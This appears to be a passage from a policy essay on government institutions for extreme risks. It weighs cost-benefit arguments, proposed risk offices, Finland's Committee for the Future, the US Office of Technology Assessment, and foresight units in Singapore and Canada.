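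They then propose a package of measures for the United States. It includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. The items they price come to about $320 billion over ten years, and they allow for up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. In other words, if there were 1,000 worlds like ours, it would prevent a catastrophe in one of them. The rest is arithmetic:

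1. The world's population will stay below 9 billion during the decade, so a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying.
2. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. The Department of Transportation values a "statistical life" at between $7 million and $16.5 million. Officials work this out from what people will pay, or how much extra they want to earn, for small changes in their risk of death. The lowest value gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion.
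4. Analysts count later benefits for less than immediate ones. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate officials use, leaves $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test because its benefit exceeds its $400 billion cost. Each American would pay about $120 a year for ten years to reduce the risk of dying in a catastrophe by about 1 in 1,800.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people already alive. Those people's share of the benefit is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Even a voter who cares nothing about future generations or foreigners should therefore want the package. Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. The latter would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and they think voters would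 never accept it.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate than 0.1, but they admit a chapter is too short to fully defend even the lower figure. The table shows how the benefit changes, first with their most cautious assumptions and then with the Department of Transportation's main value for a life and a lower discount rate. The cost is $400 billion in every case.

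| Assumed reduction in risk over the decade | Benefit at $7 million per life, discounted at 7% | Benefit at $11.8 million per life, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | $8.05 trillion |
| 0.1 points | $646 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 0.01 points (ten times smaller) | $65 billion | $161 billion |
| 0.001 points (a hundred times smaller) | $6.5 billion | $16 billion |

If the reduction is ten times smaller than assumed, the package's costs exceed its benefits on both sets of figures. It breaks even at a reduction of about 1 in 1,600 on the cautious figures and about 1 in 4,000 on the others.

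Much of the disagreement is about how large the risk is to begin with. If it is 1.85% per decade, the package has to remove only about a twentieth of it, but if it is ten times smaller, the package has to remove more than half, which is much harder to believe. The result also depends on how officials value a life. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the benefit falls to $412 billion, barely more than the cost. American medical researchers often use $50,000, which would halve the benefit, although Shulman and Thornley consider that value badly out of date.

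The argument for the pandemic measures is firmer because it doesn't depend on guessing how likely an unprecedented disaster is. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, so the risk is roughly 1% a year. Reducing it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

All of these figures are for the measures, and a research body that might recommend them would cost far less. At $50 million a year, it would pay for itself on the cautious figures if it reduced the risk of catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 1.3 million. But it can only reduce the risk if somebody acts on its advice, and then the cost of those actions counts too.

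### Four objections

Sceptics say that nobody can estimate the probabilities, and Shulman and Thornley's estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points illustrates the problem. They support it only by asking readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds and consider whether the measures would save at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar. They have more evidence for the size of the risk, including near misses, statistical models and trends in technology, and they say those estimates needn't be exact. But none of this evidence shows how much the measures would reduce the risk, so the 0.1-point figure could be ten times too high.

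A more convincing argument is that uncertainty is a reason to pay people to study the risks. Some preparations make sense even when nobody can estimate how likely a disaster is. The Lords committee wanted the government to plan for consequences that different disasters share, such as a long power cut, which could follow a solar storm, a cyberattack or a war. Such planning doesn't help with prevention, though, and a government deciding whether to restrict dangerous laboratory work still needs some idea of how dangerous it is.

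Existing departments could do the work instead, which is roughly what the British government told the Lords. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the government cited a Treasury centre for risk management, a new ministerial subcommittee and a planned study of long-term trends. It also worried that a new office might make the people who manage risks less accountable. For example, a health minister could leave pandemics to the office and then blame it when one occurred.

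An independent body could check departments' work while departments kept responsibility for managing each risk. Departments have most of the experts, but without such a body they would be judging their own plans. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's emergency planning team, told the Lords committee that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round".

A body without power may produce reports that nobody reads. Boyd and Wilson admit that New Zealand's governments sometimes seem to ignore the parliamentary commissioner for the environment, whose office is the model for their proposal. There is no complete answer to this problem, but a permanent body can keep its proposals up to date until one of Kingdon's policy windows opens, when a report that was once ignored can become useful.

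Giving the body power over elected governments creates the opposite problem, because voters couldn't remove the people making the decisions. Shulman and Thornley accept that the public may fear what people devoted to the distant future would do with "imperfectly accountable power". They want such people to commit to measures that pass a cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for out of concern for the future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, for example, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. Voters would still have to trust the people in power to keep that commitment.

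An institution with strong powers may not last. In Cargill and John's book, John and MacAskill note that Hungary and Israel each created a powerful commissioner for future generations, and that each office lasted only about four or five years in that form. They conclude that institutions with a veto or similar powers are currently too partisan to survive a change of government.

### Where to put it

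Boyd and Wilson want a body that looks ahead, sees all the risks together, coordinates departments, stays out of party politics, works openly, adapts and answers for its work. They compared eight places for it in New Zealand:

| Place | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Already exists, and works close to the people who decide | Keeps its risk register secret, and politicians could misuse it |
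| Commissioner who reports to parliament | Independent, with wide powers and clear responsibility | Outside the core of government, so ministers can ignore the advice |
| Committee of MPs | Likely to last, and can hold inquiries | Political, and parliament has made too little use of experts |
| Independent commission | Can advise without party pressure | Too far from the centre to compare every risk |
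| Team under the chief science adviser | Offers specialist skills to every ministry | Its work can change with the adviser or the government |
| Ministry for the future | Brings many experts together | A minister controls it, and it would struggle to work across other ministries |
| Auditor-general | Already independent of the government | Risk would be one task among many |
| Futures advisers in every ministry | Close to the experts on each subject | Familiar problems crowd out new ones, and nobody compares the risks |

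They chose a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks who would work with a committee of MPs. The commissioner would also help government departments with the long-term briefings that New Zealand law requires them to publish every three years. They acknowledge that ministers could still ignore the commissioner. The committee might help, since MPs can question ministers in public.

The Lords committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, an official body outside any department, led by a new Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, audit the country's preparations and commission research. It would have an expert council to challenge it and a digital library of lessons from past emergencies and exercises.

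These proposals differ on how close the body should be to politicians. Boyd and Wilson want to separate extreme risks from day-to-day politics. The Lords committee thought British ministers were already too detached from risk assessment, because officials did most of it and ministers mainly approved it at the end. Ministers who take no part in setting priorities are less likely to fund them.

A body close to the prime minister can also get attention quickly, but an office inside the government will struggle to say that the prime minister's own policy is the danger. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, told the Lords committee that governments don't properly assess the risks of their major political decisions. I would put the auditors in parliament and keep a small team near the prime minister to receive their findings. This would cost more, but each body would make up for the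 other's main weakness.

The British government agreed in principle with the office the Lords had proposed, but postponed a decision until after other reviews, including the Covid-19 Inquiry. In January 2023 a minister told the Lords that the government had set up a resilience directorate and a crisis unit in the Cabinet Office, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). These changes gave the government more staff for emergencies but no independent auditor. In July 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended an independent body established by law.

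### What powers to give it

The weakest option is a body that can only give advice. It threatens nobody, so a government has little reason to abolish it or listen to it.

Giving the institution a right to a reply would add almost nothing to its cost. John and MacAskill suggest that a research institution could require legislators to read its advice and respond. A minister could still refuse to stockpile protective equipment, for example, but would have to give a reason that journalists could quote if a pandemic came. Officials may learn to write polite replies that commit nobody to anything. In its reply to the Lords, the Cabinet Office agreed "with the principle" of one recommendation after another, so the institution should also be able to ask what has happened since a reply was given.

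John and MacAskill would also require a "posterity impact statement" for any proposed law with significant effects beyond the next few years. It would work like the environmental assessments that developers must often produce before they build. A weak version would rely on embarrassing legislators, while a strong one could make them pay for insurance against the expected harm. A British bill of 2020 would have made public bodies assess effects at least 25 years ahead or explain why they hadn't.

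John and MacAskill want to count harms centuries away without discounting them merely for being distant. At the 7% discount rate in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, a life saved in a hundred years counts for about 1/870 of a life saved today. But hardly anyone can say what a tax law will do in a century, so many statements would cost money to produce and still be guesswork.

A power to delay decisions would give MPs and the public time to react without taking the final choice away from an elected government. Britain's House of Lords can already hold up most bills for about a year. A power to delay would be dangerous in an emergency, when a government may need to act within days. It makes most sense for irreversible decisions, which Boyd and Wilson want the body they propose to consider especially carefully.

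The strongest option is a veto. John and MacAskill imagine a second chamber of parliament, devoted to future generations, that would have to approve every law. Its members would be citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some randomly selected experts. The size of their pensions would depend on how well their decisions turned out decades later, so the proposal includes an age limit to make it likely that members would live to receive them.

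John and MacAskill call the chamber speculative and think it would need a stronger culture of long-term thinking than any country has today. The chamber also has a legitimacy problem that better pensions can't solve, because future people can't complain when it misjudges what they want. A veto is better at stopping bad laws than at making a government prepare, and many extreme risks get worse because governments do nothing.

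### Scope, money and staff

John and MacAskill want a research institution to study everything of long-term importance, so that it can change subjects as the world changes. Boyd and Wilson would limit their commissioner to extreme risks because they fear that familiar long-term issues would otherwise push out strange ones such as AI. The Lords' office would cover national emergencies, including ordinary ones.

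A body with a narrow scope protects the neglected subjects, but it may go decades without a visible success, which makes it easy to cut. One with a broad scope can show that it is useful during more common disasters, such as floods, but its staff may end up spending all their time on them. One compromise is to give the body a broad scope and a legal duty to report separately on the worst risks.

Boyd and Wilson want a law that guarantees the body's funding. Such a law would help, but a law didn't stop the American pandemic office from losing almost all its staff. It would be safer for parliament to set the budget for several years at a time and for the head of the body to do the hiring. Even so, a determined majority could repeal the law.

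Whoever chooses the head of the body can control it. A prime minister, for example, might pick someone unlikely to challenge the government. John and MacAskill suggest letting professional associations choose the researchers, which would keep politicians out of the selection but give the professions influence over rules that affect their own members. Boyd and Wilson want a leader chosen for understanding extreme risks, but most people who qualify are already convinced that the risks are large. Appointing at least one well-informed sceptic to the advisory council would help balance this.

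John and MacAskill also propose a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens. Members would serve full time for about two years, earn roughly as much as legislators and choose their own subjects. The assembly could only advise, but governments might find it harder to dismiss ordinary citizens than a panel of experts. A research body could supply the assembly with evidence, and the assembly could consider what people were willing to give up.

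### What to publish

The Lords committee thought much of the government's confidential risk assessment didn't need to be secret. Secrecy was hindering the government's own advisers, because some of the public bodies that check the assessment of natural hazards lacked the security clearance to see all of it. New Zealand also keeps its register of national risks secret. After the Christchurch mosque attacks of 2019, officials released a partial summary of the terrorism entry, but only because a journalist had asked for it.

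There are good reasons to keep some details secret. A published list of weak points in the electricity grid would help an attacker, and a detailed account of how to make a virus deadlier could do more harm than the report prevented. But keeping plans secret gives no protection against a solar storm. Boyd and Wilson, and the Lords committee, want publication to be the default, with exceptions for sensitive material.

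Deciding who makes the exceptions is hard, because officials who fear criticism can call almost anything a security matter. The independent body could review their decisions, and a few members of parliament with security clearance could settle disputes. But the body would then need staff who can read secret documents, which would make it more dependent on the security services that grant clearance.

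## Parliamentary committees and technology assessment offices

Parliaments have already tried some of the kinds of institution that reformers now propose for extreme risks. In a future committee, elected legislators study long-term change. A technology assessment office employs experts to study a technology's likely effects and advise legislators. Finland has the oldest future committee, and the United States had the best-known technology assessment office until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

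### How Finland got its committee

Eero Paloheimo, an academic and member of the Greens, won a seat in Finland's parliament in 1987. He told reporters that politics was too short-sighted, and he spent five years lobbying his colleagues one by one. By 1992, 167 of the 200 members had signed his proposal to amend the constitution so that every new government would have to present its long-term plans. That was a record for a private member's bill, according to *The Model for Parliaments in the Future?* (Arter 2000). The timing helped him, because the Soviet Union had just collapsed, Finland was in its worst recession, and the government had applied to join what became the European Union.

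Parliament's Constitutional Committee objected that a government shouldn't have to report on plans beyond its own term. Martti Tiuri, a Conservative and former professor of radio technology, proposed a compromise that left the constitution unchanged but asked the government to consider making such reports a regular duty. Parliament passed the compromise by 96 votes to 54. When the first report arrived in autumn 1993, parliament created a temporary committee to respond to it. The members disagreed on many points, and they tossed a coin to decide whether countries receiving Finnish aid should have to provide family planning.

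Parliament made the committee permanent in a free vote in December 1999, by 96 to 73. The Constitutional Committee had voted 13 to 4 against this, and several party leaders also opposed it. Critics said that every committee should think about the future and that a committee with no laws to examine had no place in parliament. An older colleague told one new member who wanted to join that it was "a bit of a hoo-ha committee".

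Admirers sometimes exaggerate what Finland's future committee achieved. In *Anticipatory Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, a talk to a world summit of future committees, Glenn (2023) repeated a claim that the committee helped Finland recover after the fall of the Soviet Union. That is doubtful, because the committee finished its first report in December 1994, when the economy was already growing again. Glenn argues more convincingly that the committee lasted because it never controlled any money and every party had a seat, so its work could continue when the government changed.

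### What the committee does

The committee has 17 members, and its counterpart in the cabinet is the prime minister. Other committees spend most of their time on government bills, but this one mainly answers the government's report on the future and runs its own projects. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, explain how the exchange with the government works:

1. The prime minister and cabinet choose a theme, such as the ageing population or the future of work. The Prime Minister's Office leads the writing of the report and sends it to parliament about halfway through the four-year term.
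2. The committee hears dozens of experts, including more academics than other committees usually invite, and writes a reply of roughly the same length.
3. The reply contains resolutions about what the government should do. They become parliament's instructions once the full chamber approves them.
4. The government reports each year on what it has done about them. A resolution stays in force until the committee ends it, even if an election brings in a new government.

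The last step is the most valuable, because few parliamentary requests last longer than the government that received them. In practice, many resolutions are so general that no single ministry clearly has to act. *Proactive parliaments*, a case study from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, calls the requirements binding, but Koskimaa and Raunio describe them as general guidelines at best. The committee also tends to deliver its reply at the end of the term, when members have other things to do.

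The committee now spends most of its effort on its own projects. In 1996 parliament put it in charge of studying the effects of technology, and it began by commissioning outside experts to report on genetically modified crops and computers in schools. Half the members of each steering group came from other committees, and they made sure the experts wrote in language politicians could understand.

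Between 2000 and 2018 the committee published 76 reports on subjects from nanotechnology to local democracy. More than a third of them were well over 100 pages long. It managed this with four staff and a research budget of about €70,000 a year, largely because outside researchers were willing to help. In the same period it sent 82 formal opinions to other committees, of which only one concerned legislation.

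### What researchers found about its influence

In January 2000 Arter sent a questionnaire to all 17 members, and about 70% replied. Of these, 73% thought the committee had been at least reasonably successful in bringing a long-term view to parliament's decisions, and nearly 82% thought the same about its efforts to stimulate public debate. These percentages match eight and nine people out of eleven, and the respondents were judging their own work. Half of them thought other members of parliament considered the committee low-status, and none thought those members considered it high-status.

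Tarja Filatov, the deputy chair, told Arter in an interview that "the committee itself has not done so much", but that its members had contributed significantly elsewhere. A senior official told him that the reports were good and had made members of parliament more aware of the long term, but had not directly affected everyday legislation.

Koskimaa and Raunio interviewed 14 people in spring 2019, half of them senior parliamentary officials, and came to a similar conclusion. Few members of parliament read the long reports. Ministry officials, who draft policy, seem to read them more. The interviewees recalled that ideas from reports on welfare reform, digital education and population had later appeared in government programmes, but they also remembered very good reports that had no effect.

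Four of the six people who became prime minister between 2000 and the interviews had sat on the committee. One of them, Juha Sipilä, started policies on subjects he had worked on there. Another, Jyrki Katainen, said that his two terms on the committee had significantly affected his political priorities, but he said so at its 25th anniversary celebration, where guests were likely to praise it. Ambitious politicians with broad interests may also have been more likely to join. A fairer test of the committee's influence would compare its members with similar politicians who asked for a seat and didn't get one.

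In a later article, Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, used 18 interviews to describe three ways in which such a committee could affect policy:

- **It widens the circle of people involved.** Opposition politicians, academics, companies and charities can all contribute, and they have a reason to keep contributing because the committee will still exist after the next election. One interviewee contrasted this with Sweden, where new governments have usually stopped their predecessors' foresight projects.
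- **It makes the government show its work.** A government that has to send its report to parliament exposes its assumptions to questions. The committee has also pushed ministries to put more effort into the reports.
- **It involves citizens.** In 2013 the committee used a website to collect ideas for a law on off-road traffic. Finland's other committees meet behind closed doors and have shown little interest in consulting the public.

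Koskimaa and Raunio call the committee's direct effects on policy selective at best and hard to separate from those of the wider network of Finnish forecasters and planners. Their strongest claim is that this network would probably not have become so well established without the committee. That is plausible, but they studied only Finland, so they couldn't compare it with a similar country that had a network but no committee.

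### AI and extreme risks on the committee's agenda

In April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future invited two characters generated by OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to a meeting about the United Nations' goals for 2030 (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2023, *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*). The publications listed on its web page (Parliament of Finland, *Committee for the Future*) include *Black swans* (2013), about what might change the world next, and a 2025 study of humanoid robots up to the 2040s, but none has an English title that mentions human extinction.

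Its most recent reply to the government comes closer to existential risk. In 2025 the government submitted four scenarios for 2045: a world of cooperation, a world of technology giants, a world of rival blocs and a world that is breaking apart. It also set out four paths for each of 14 major uncertainties, and one of the security paths is titled "existential insecurity". The report includes surprising events that could upset any scenario, such as an ice age in Europe or space debris that destroys the satellites people depend on.

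Experts told the committee that the work was of high quality but gave no probabilities, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), the text of the reply. The work also did not separate likely developments from unlikely ones that would have very large effects. This is a serious gap for anyone using the scenarios to prepare for extreme risks, because a minister can't tell from them whether an ice age deserves more money than a shortage of nurses.

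The committee then held hearings on seven themes, including the threats and opportunities of AI. Its chair, Anna Kontula, presented the results in a parliamentary debate (Parliament of Finland, *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd*, 2026). She said that AI could increase inequality, destabilise the labour market and help hostile groups influence people, and that preparing for it was urgent. She didn't mention human extinction or losing control of AI. The committee asked the government to prepare better for changes caused by AI and to assess the likelihood and impact of its scenarios more systematically.

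The committee wanted civil servants to finish their broad analysis before each election, so that parties could use it in their campaigns and in coalition talks. In the debate, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo agreed, and said that such a paper would have been very valuable when he was forming his own government. His agreement fits the research on the committee's influence. He was more cautious about the committee's proposal for a law on responsibility to future generations, which he called at least worth investigating.

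Even the committee's own members don't always make it a priority. On 25 February 2026 the government's report was on the agenda, but only four members were present at the roll call, too few for a valid meeting. The minutes, Parliament of Finland's *Pöytäkirja TuVP 6/2026 vp* (2026), list ten members who attended at least part of the meeting. This was only one meeting, but Tiuri had the same trouble in the 1990s, when members came and went throughout the sessions.

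### The spread to other parliaments

Nearly all the other future committees took some inspiration from Finland's. Koskimaa and Raunio counted eight in their 2024 article. The IPU adds one that Paraguay's Senate created in late 2023, which makes nine if the others all still exist.

| Parliament | Created | Members | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1993 | 17 | Replies to the government's reports on the future |
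| Chile (Senate) | 2012 | 5 | Lithium, space policy, neurotechnology |
| Brazil (Senate) | 2013 | 11 | Public hearing on access to digital tools |
| Austria (upper house) | 2015 | 16 | Reports on technology and innovation |
| Iceland | 2018, moved to parliament in 2021 | 11 | Seminar on AI, review of the government's AI plan |
| Philippines (Senate) | 2019 | 15 | Sustainable development |
| Lithuania | 2020 | 19 | National strategy for 2050 |
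| Uruguay | 2021 | 15 | The future of work |
| Paraguay (Senate) | 2023 | – | Opinions on bills about science, AI and data |

Estonia and South Korea have research centres attached to their parliaments rather than committees for the future. South Korea's finance ministry and some members of parliament had blocked a committee. In Estonia, about a third of members of parliament take part in the centre's work, but only about a tenth are actively interested. The German parliament has twice rejected a committee for the future because existing committees feared that it would override them.

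The IPU credits several of these bodies with practical results, but not all of the examples are persuasive. Lithuania's committee adopted a resolution on energy independence in May 2022, and the energy ministry responded with a plan for more efficient public buildings. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and Lithuania had already stopped importing Russian gas, so ministers already had a strong reason to pursue energy independence. The case for the Philippine committee is stronger. It led the creation of futures offices in the departments of education, health, and science and technology, which faced no similar emergency.

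In their 2023 comparison, Koskimaa and Raunio found a trade-off between influence and survival, similar to the one John and MacAskill found with the powerful commissioners in Israel and Hungary. In a 2020 article, Koskimaa and Raunio wrote that the Finnish committee could be seen as a "harmless sideshow", and gave this as a reason it had lasted so long.

The trade-off isn't firmly established, because the comparison covers only ten surviving bodies and three that failed, and most of the survivors are less than 15 years old. Purely advisory bodies can also fail. Argentina's Senate created one, a commission on the future, in mid-2019, but it disappeared that December when the government changed, before it had finished its first study.

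### Chile's amendment on brain data

Chile's committee is the best exception to this pattern, because it works on legislation yet has lasted since 2012. It helped pass the 2018 law that created a science ministry, and it made sure the law included a council to propose long-term strategies.

The committee's most famous achievement concerns neurotechnology, which includes headsets that record electrical signals from the brain. In October 2020 its five members introduced an amendment to Chile's constitution to protect brain activity and the information that devices collect from it. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who had been calling for "neurorights" since 2017, advised them. The amendment became law in October 2021. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court cited it when ordering Emotiv, an American company, to delete the brain data of a customer, Guido Girardi, the former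 senator who had chaired the committee and led the campaign for the amendment.

Chile would very likely not have changed its constitution so early without Girardi and Yuste. No other country had made such a change, and no scandal had made the subject urgent. The committee probably mattered less than they did. It gave Girardi four co-sponsors from other parties or factions and a place to hear scientists, but he had been a senator since 2006 and could have introduced the amendment anyway.

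The amendment also cost the government almost nothing, and Chile had no large neurotechnology industry to oppose it. Some lawyers thought the amendment was unnecessary because the constitution already protected privacy and mental integrity. The court relied on both the amendment and existing law, so it might have made the same order without the amendment. A committee that wanted to stop a profitable technology, or to spend billions preparing for a pandemic, would face much stronger opposition.

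### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the late 1960s, members of the US Congress had to vote on pollution controls, supersonic airliners and other technical projects, and they often relied on advice from the government agencies that wanted the money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 as its own source of advice, and the office began work in 1974.

A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, oversaw the US Office of Technology Assessment. Most studies began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could also ask on behalf of the minority party. If the board approved the request, the staff recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, including those who disagreed with each other. The staff and contractors wrote the report, and dozens of outsiders reviewed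 the draft. The board then voted on whether to release the report, but didn't have to endorse its contents. The office set out policy options and their likely effects but didn't usually recommend one, since that would have meant taking sides.

By the 1990s the US Office of Technology Assessment had about 200 staff, including temporary ones, and cost about $22 million a year. It produced roughly 750 reports and shorter papers in total. A major study typically took 18 months to two years.

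One of the office's studies helped change how employers could use lie detectors. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use them more widely on federal employees, to find out who was leaking secrets. A House committee asked the office whether the tests worked. The office's staff reviewed the research and reported in November that they had found some evidence for using a polygraph to investigate a specific crime, but very little for using one to screen large numbers of people.

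A calculation shows the difficulty with screening. If 10 of 10,000 employees leak secrets and the test is right 90% of the time, it would flag nine of the leakers and wrongly flag 999 innocent people.

The administration shelved its plan in 1984. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from screening workers with polygraphs, and supporters of the ban used the office's findings. The study wasn't the only cause, since trade unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned against the tests for years and many states had already restricted them. But it gave members of Congress a source that neither the unions nor polygraph makers had funded.

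The office also studied hypothetical disasters. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), written for the Senate's foreign relations committee, described the consequences of attacks ranging from a strike on a single city to an all-out war. It gave estimates that the largest attack could kill between 70 and 160 million Americans, and stressed that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important. In 1993 the office estimated that an aircraft spraying 100 kilograms of anthrax over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending on the weather. Congress asked for these studies to inform its decisions on arms control and weapons proliferation.

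### Why Congress closed it

In November 1994 the Republicans won control of both houses of Congress after promising to cut government, including Congress's own budget. Closing the Office of Technology Assessment was an easy way to show that they meant it, although the office accounted for only about 1% of that budget. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an attempt to save it, and the House voted to keep a smaller version at the Library of Congress. The Senate disagreed, and the office closed in September 1995.

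Critics also called the Office of Technology Assessment slow and biased towards the Democrats. The complaint about speed was fair, because legislators often have to vote long before a two-year study is finished. The charge of bias is harder to accept. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the office had learned to be neutral because it had to serve committees and parties that disagreed with one another. Some conservatives had nonetheless disliked it since the 1970s, when they thought Senator Edward Kennedy had too much influence over it, and they disliked it more after it questioned President Reagan's planned missile shield.

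Nothing replaced the Office of Technology Assessment for several years. Congress then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, to take on some technology assessments, beginning with a trial study in 2002. The GAO created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. It has the staff and independence for the job, but Congress no longer has a bipartisan board of its own members to choose the subjects and defend the work. Congress never repealed the law that created the old office and could revive it by funding it. A House committee approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

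### A German office that survived

Several European parliaments copied the American office, and their network now has 13 full members. The German parliament has had its own office since 1990 and hires an institute in Karlsruhe to run it under a renewable contract. Any committee or party group can suggest a subject, and representatives of all the parties try to agree on which ones to study, so the opposition has a direct say. An incoming government has less reason to see the office as serving its opponents, because its own members helped choose the studies before the election.

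The office has examined at least one extreme risk. In a report finished in 2010, it studied a power cut lasting weeks and affecting several German states. It found that water, food, fuel and health care would begin to fail within days, and that local authorities could not cope. The findings applied whatever caused the power cut, which made this the kind of study that the House of Lords committee later wanted in Britain.

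### Parties, independence and the public

Equal seats on a board are not enough to create cross-party ownership. The American office had them, but most of its requests came from committee chairs, so many ordinary members had no study of their own to be grateful for. Each term, Finland's committee gives its members time with experts, a subject they can take into other debates, and foreign trips, of which there were 39 in seven years. The trips appeal to self-interest, but they give members of every party a reason to want the committee to continue.

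Finland's committee chooses most of its own subjects, so it can study a danger that no minister has asked about, but often nobody is waiting for the answer. The American office needed a request from Congress, which made its reports more useful to their recipients but left it dependent on politicians to notice a risk. A body that studied extreme risks would need the freedom to start its own studies and a right to a reply to them.

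Very few voters know these bodies exist. The Finnish committee's reports are too long and general for most journalists, and the American office wrote mainly for Congress, so few people outside Washington noticed when it closed. Far more Germans learned about the danger of a long power cut from Marc Elsberg's thriller *Blackout* (2012) than could have learned about it from the parliamentary study.

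Being better known may not be enough to protect an office either. The Danish Board of Technology became internationally famous for its consensus conferences, but Denmark's government ended its funding, and the board has had to operate as a private foundation since 2012.

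## Foresight units and commissioners for future generations

Some governments have a small team of civil servants who study possible future developments, usually in or near the prime minister's office. Others have appointed a commissioner for future generations, an official who represents future people in government decisions. Ministers listen to foresight teams but can also close them. Commissioners have a legal mandate, which can make them harder to ignore but can also irritate the people they supervise.

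### Singapore's scanners

Singapore's Ministry of Defence began experimenting with scenarios in the late 1980s, and the Prime Minister's Office adopted the method in 1995. The government added a think tank in 2009 to work on possible blind spots, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Who We Are*.

In *Thinking About the Future* (2010), an article in the civil service journal *Ethos*, Peter Ho, then head of the civil service, explained why he wanted the centre. He mentioned the usual problems of divided ministries and busy officials, but he also thought planners had a reason to hold back, because anyone who describes a radical future may seem out of touch.

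The centre had nine staff in 2019. The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight for Governance in Singapore* (2019) sets out how they turn a faint signal into advice:

1. They read journals, news and internal memos, travel, and talk to contacts abroad, looking for surprising connections.
2. They work out where a development could lead. One tool is the "futures wheel", a diagram that shows an event's direct effects and then the effects of those effects.
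3. They ask officials in other agencies how ready Singapore is. If an agency is already dealing with the issue, they drop it, and they keep some other issues back for longer study.
4. They present the rest to a network of deputy secretaries, who are among the most senior officials in each ministry, and alert the agencies responsible.

A note on genetic tests sold directly to consumers prompted the health ministry to explore tighter limits on insurers' use of genetic information. Another, on faked video, led the law ministry to ensure that legislation on misinformation would account for new editing technology. These results are modest, and the centre chose the examples itself, but in both cases officials considered a problem before it became a crisis.

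The centre also runs a national scenarios exercise every three to five years. For one round, a team of 80 people from different agencies researched the forces that could change Singapore, while staff interviewed decision-makers about their hopes, fears and assumptions. The team turned this material into stories about plausible futures, and ministries used them to test their plans. More than 8,000 officials took part in some way, including about 2,000 who played a game based on the scenarios.

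In *Whole-of government integrated risk management in Singapore*, Ng (2013) explained that the government had built scenario planning into its annual planning and budget cycles. That link probably matters more than the quality of the scenarios, because a ministry has to prepare a budget every year whether or not its officials are interested in the future.

Singapore's other scanning programme, Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning, started in 2004 as part of the government's national security staff. It makes software that helps analysts sort large amounts of information and map connections between issues, and it trains officials to use the software. Its director, Lock Pin Chew, told Brockmann for *Integrating Foresight into Policy* (2013) that many officials were too busy with the present to work on foresight. Managers provided staff only for projects they found convincing. Chew recognised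 the danger in this, because the most useful warnings are often those mainstream policymakers find hardest to believe.

Covid-19 exposed the limits of Singapore's foresight system. The country had diversified its food supplies and opened a national centre for infectious diseases in 2019, but it underestimated the danger in the crowded dormitories where migrant workers lived. In RSIS's *Limits to Strategic Foresight* (2020), two researchers in Singapore argued that no scanning system could have predicted the pandemic in detail. They were more worried that the government had concentrated foresight in its own offices. Any government will accept only so many unwelcome ideas from its own staff, so they wanted universities, charities and friendly critics to scan for threats independently.

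None of this work focused on the risk of human extinction. Ho wrote that Singapore probably couldn't "meaningfully prepare for" a planet-killing asteroid, given the cost. That is reasonable for a small country acting alone, but almost every country could use the same argument to avoid working on almost every existential risk.

### Canada's paper on existential risk

In May 2023 Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, published a short paper titled *Global existential risks*. Few government foresight units have written about existential risk by name. The paper lists the dangers that get the most attention, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, unstoppable pandemics, nuclear war, uncontrolled AI and lone bioterrorists. According to the paper, accidental escalation to a large nuclear war seemed more likely after Russia's invasion of Ukraine than at any time since the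 fall of the Soviet Union.

Half of the paper's argument is about scepticism. Critics thought most of these risks, apart from nuclear war, were too improbable or distant to deserve much money. Controversies about some of the field's leading figures and donors had also reduced its appeal. The paper links to coverage of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had funded work on existential risk before his company collapsed. Some people preferred the idea of a "polycrisis", in which stresses in several systems, such as food, trade and migration, combine to cause more disruption than the sum of their separate effects.

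Policy Horizons Canada rejected all-or-nothing thinking, since a government can give some attention to unlikely disasters without giving them all equal attention. It ended its paper by asking how governments should divide limited money and attention between threats with different probabilities and timescales. This is the right question, but Policy Horizons didn't try to answer it. The paper included no probabilities or recommended measures, and it carried a disclaimer that its content did not necessarily represent the government's views.

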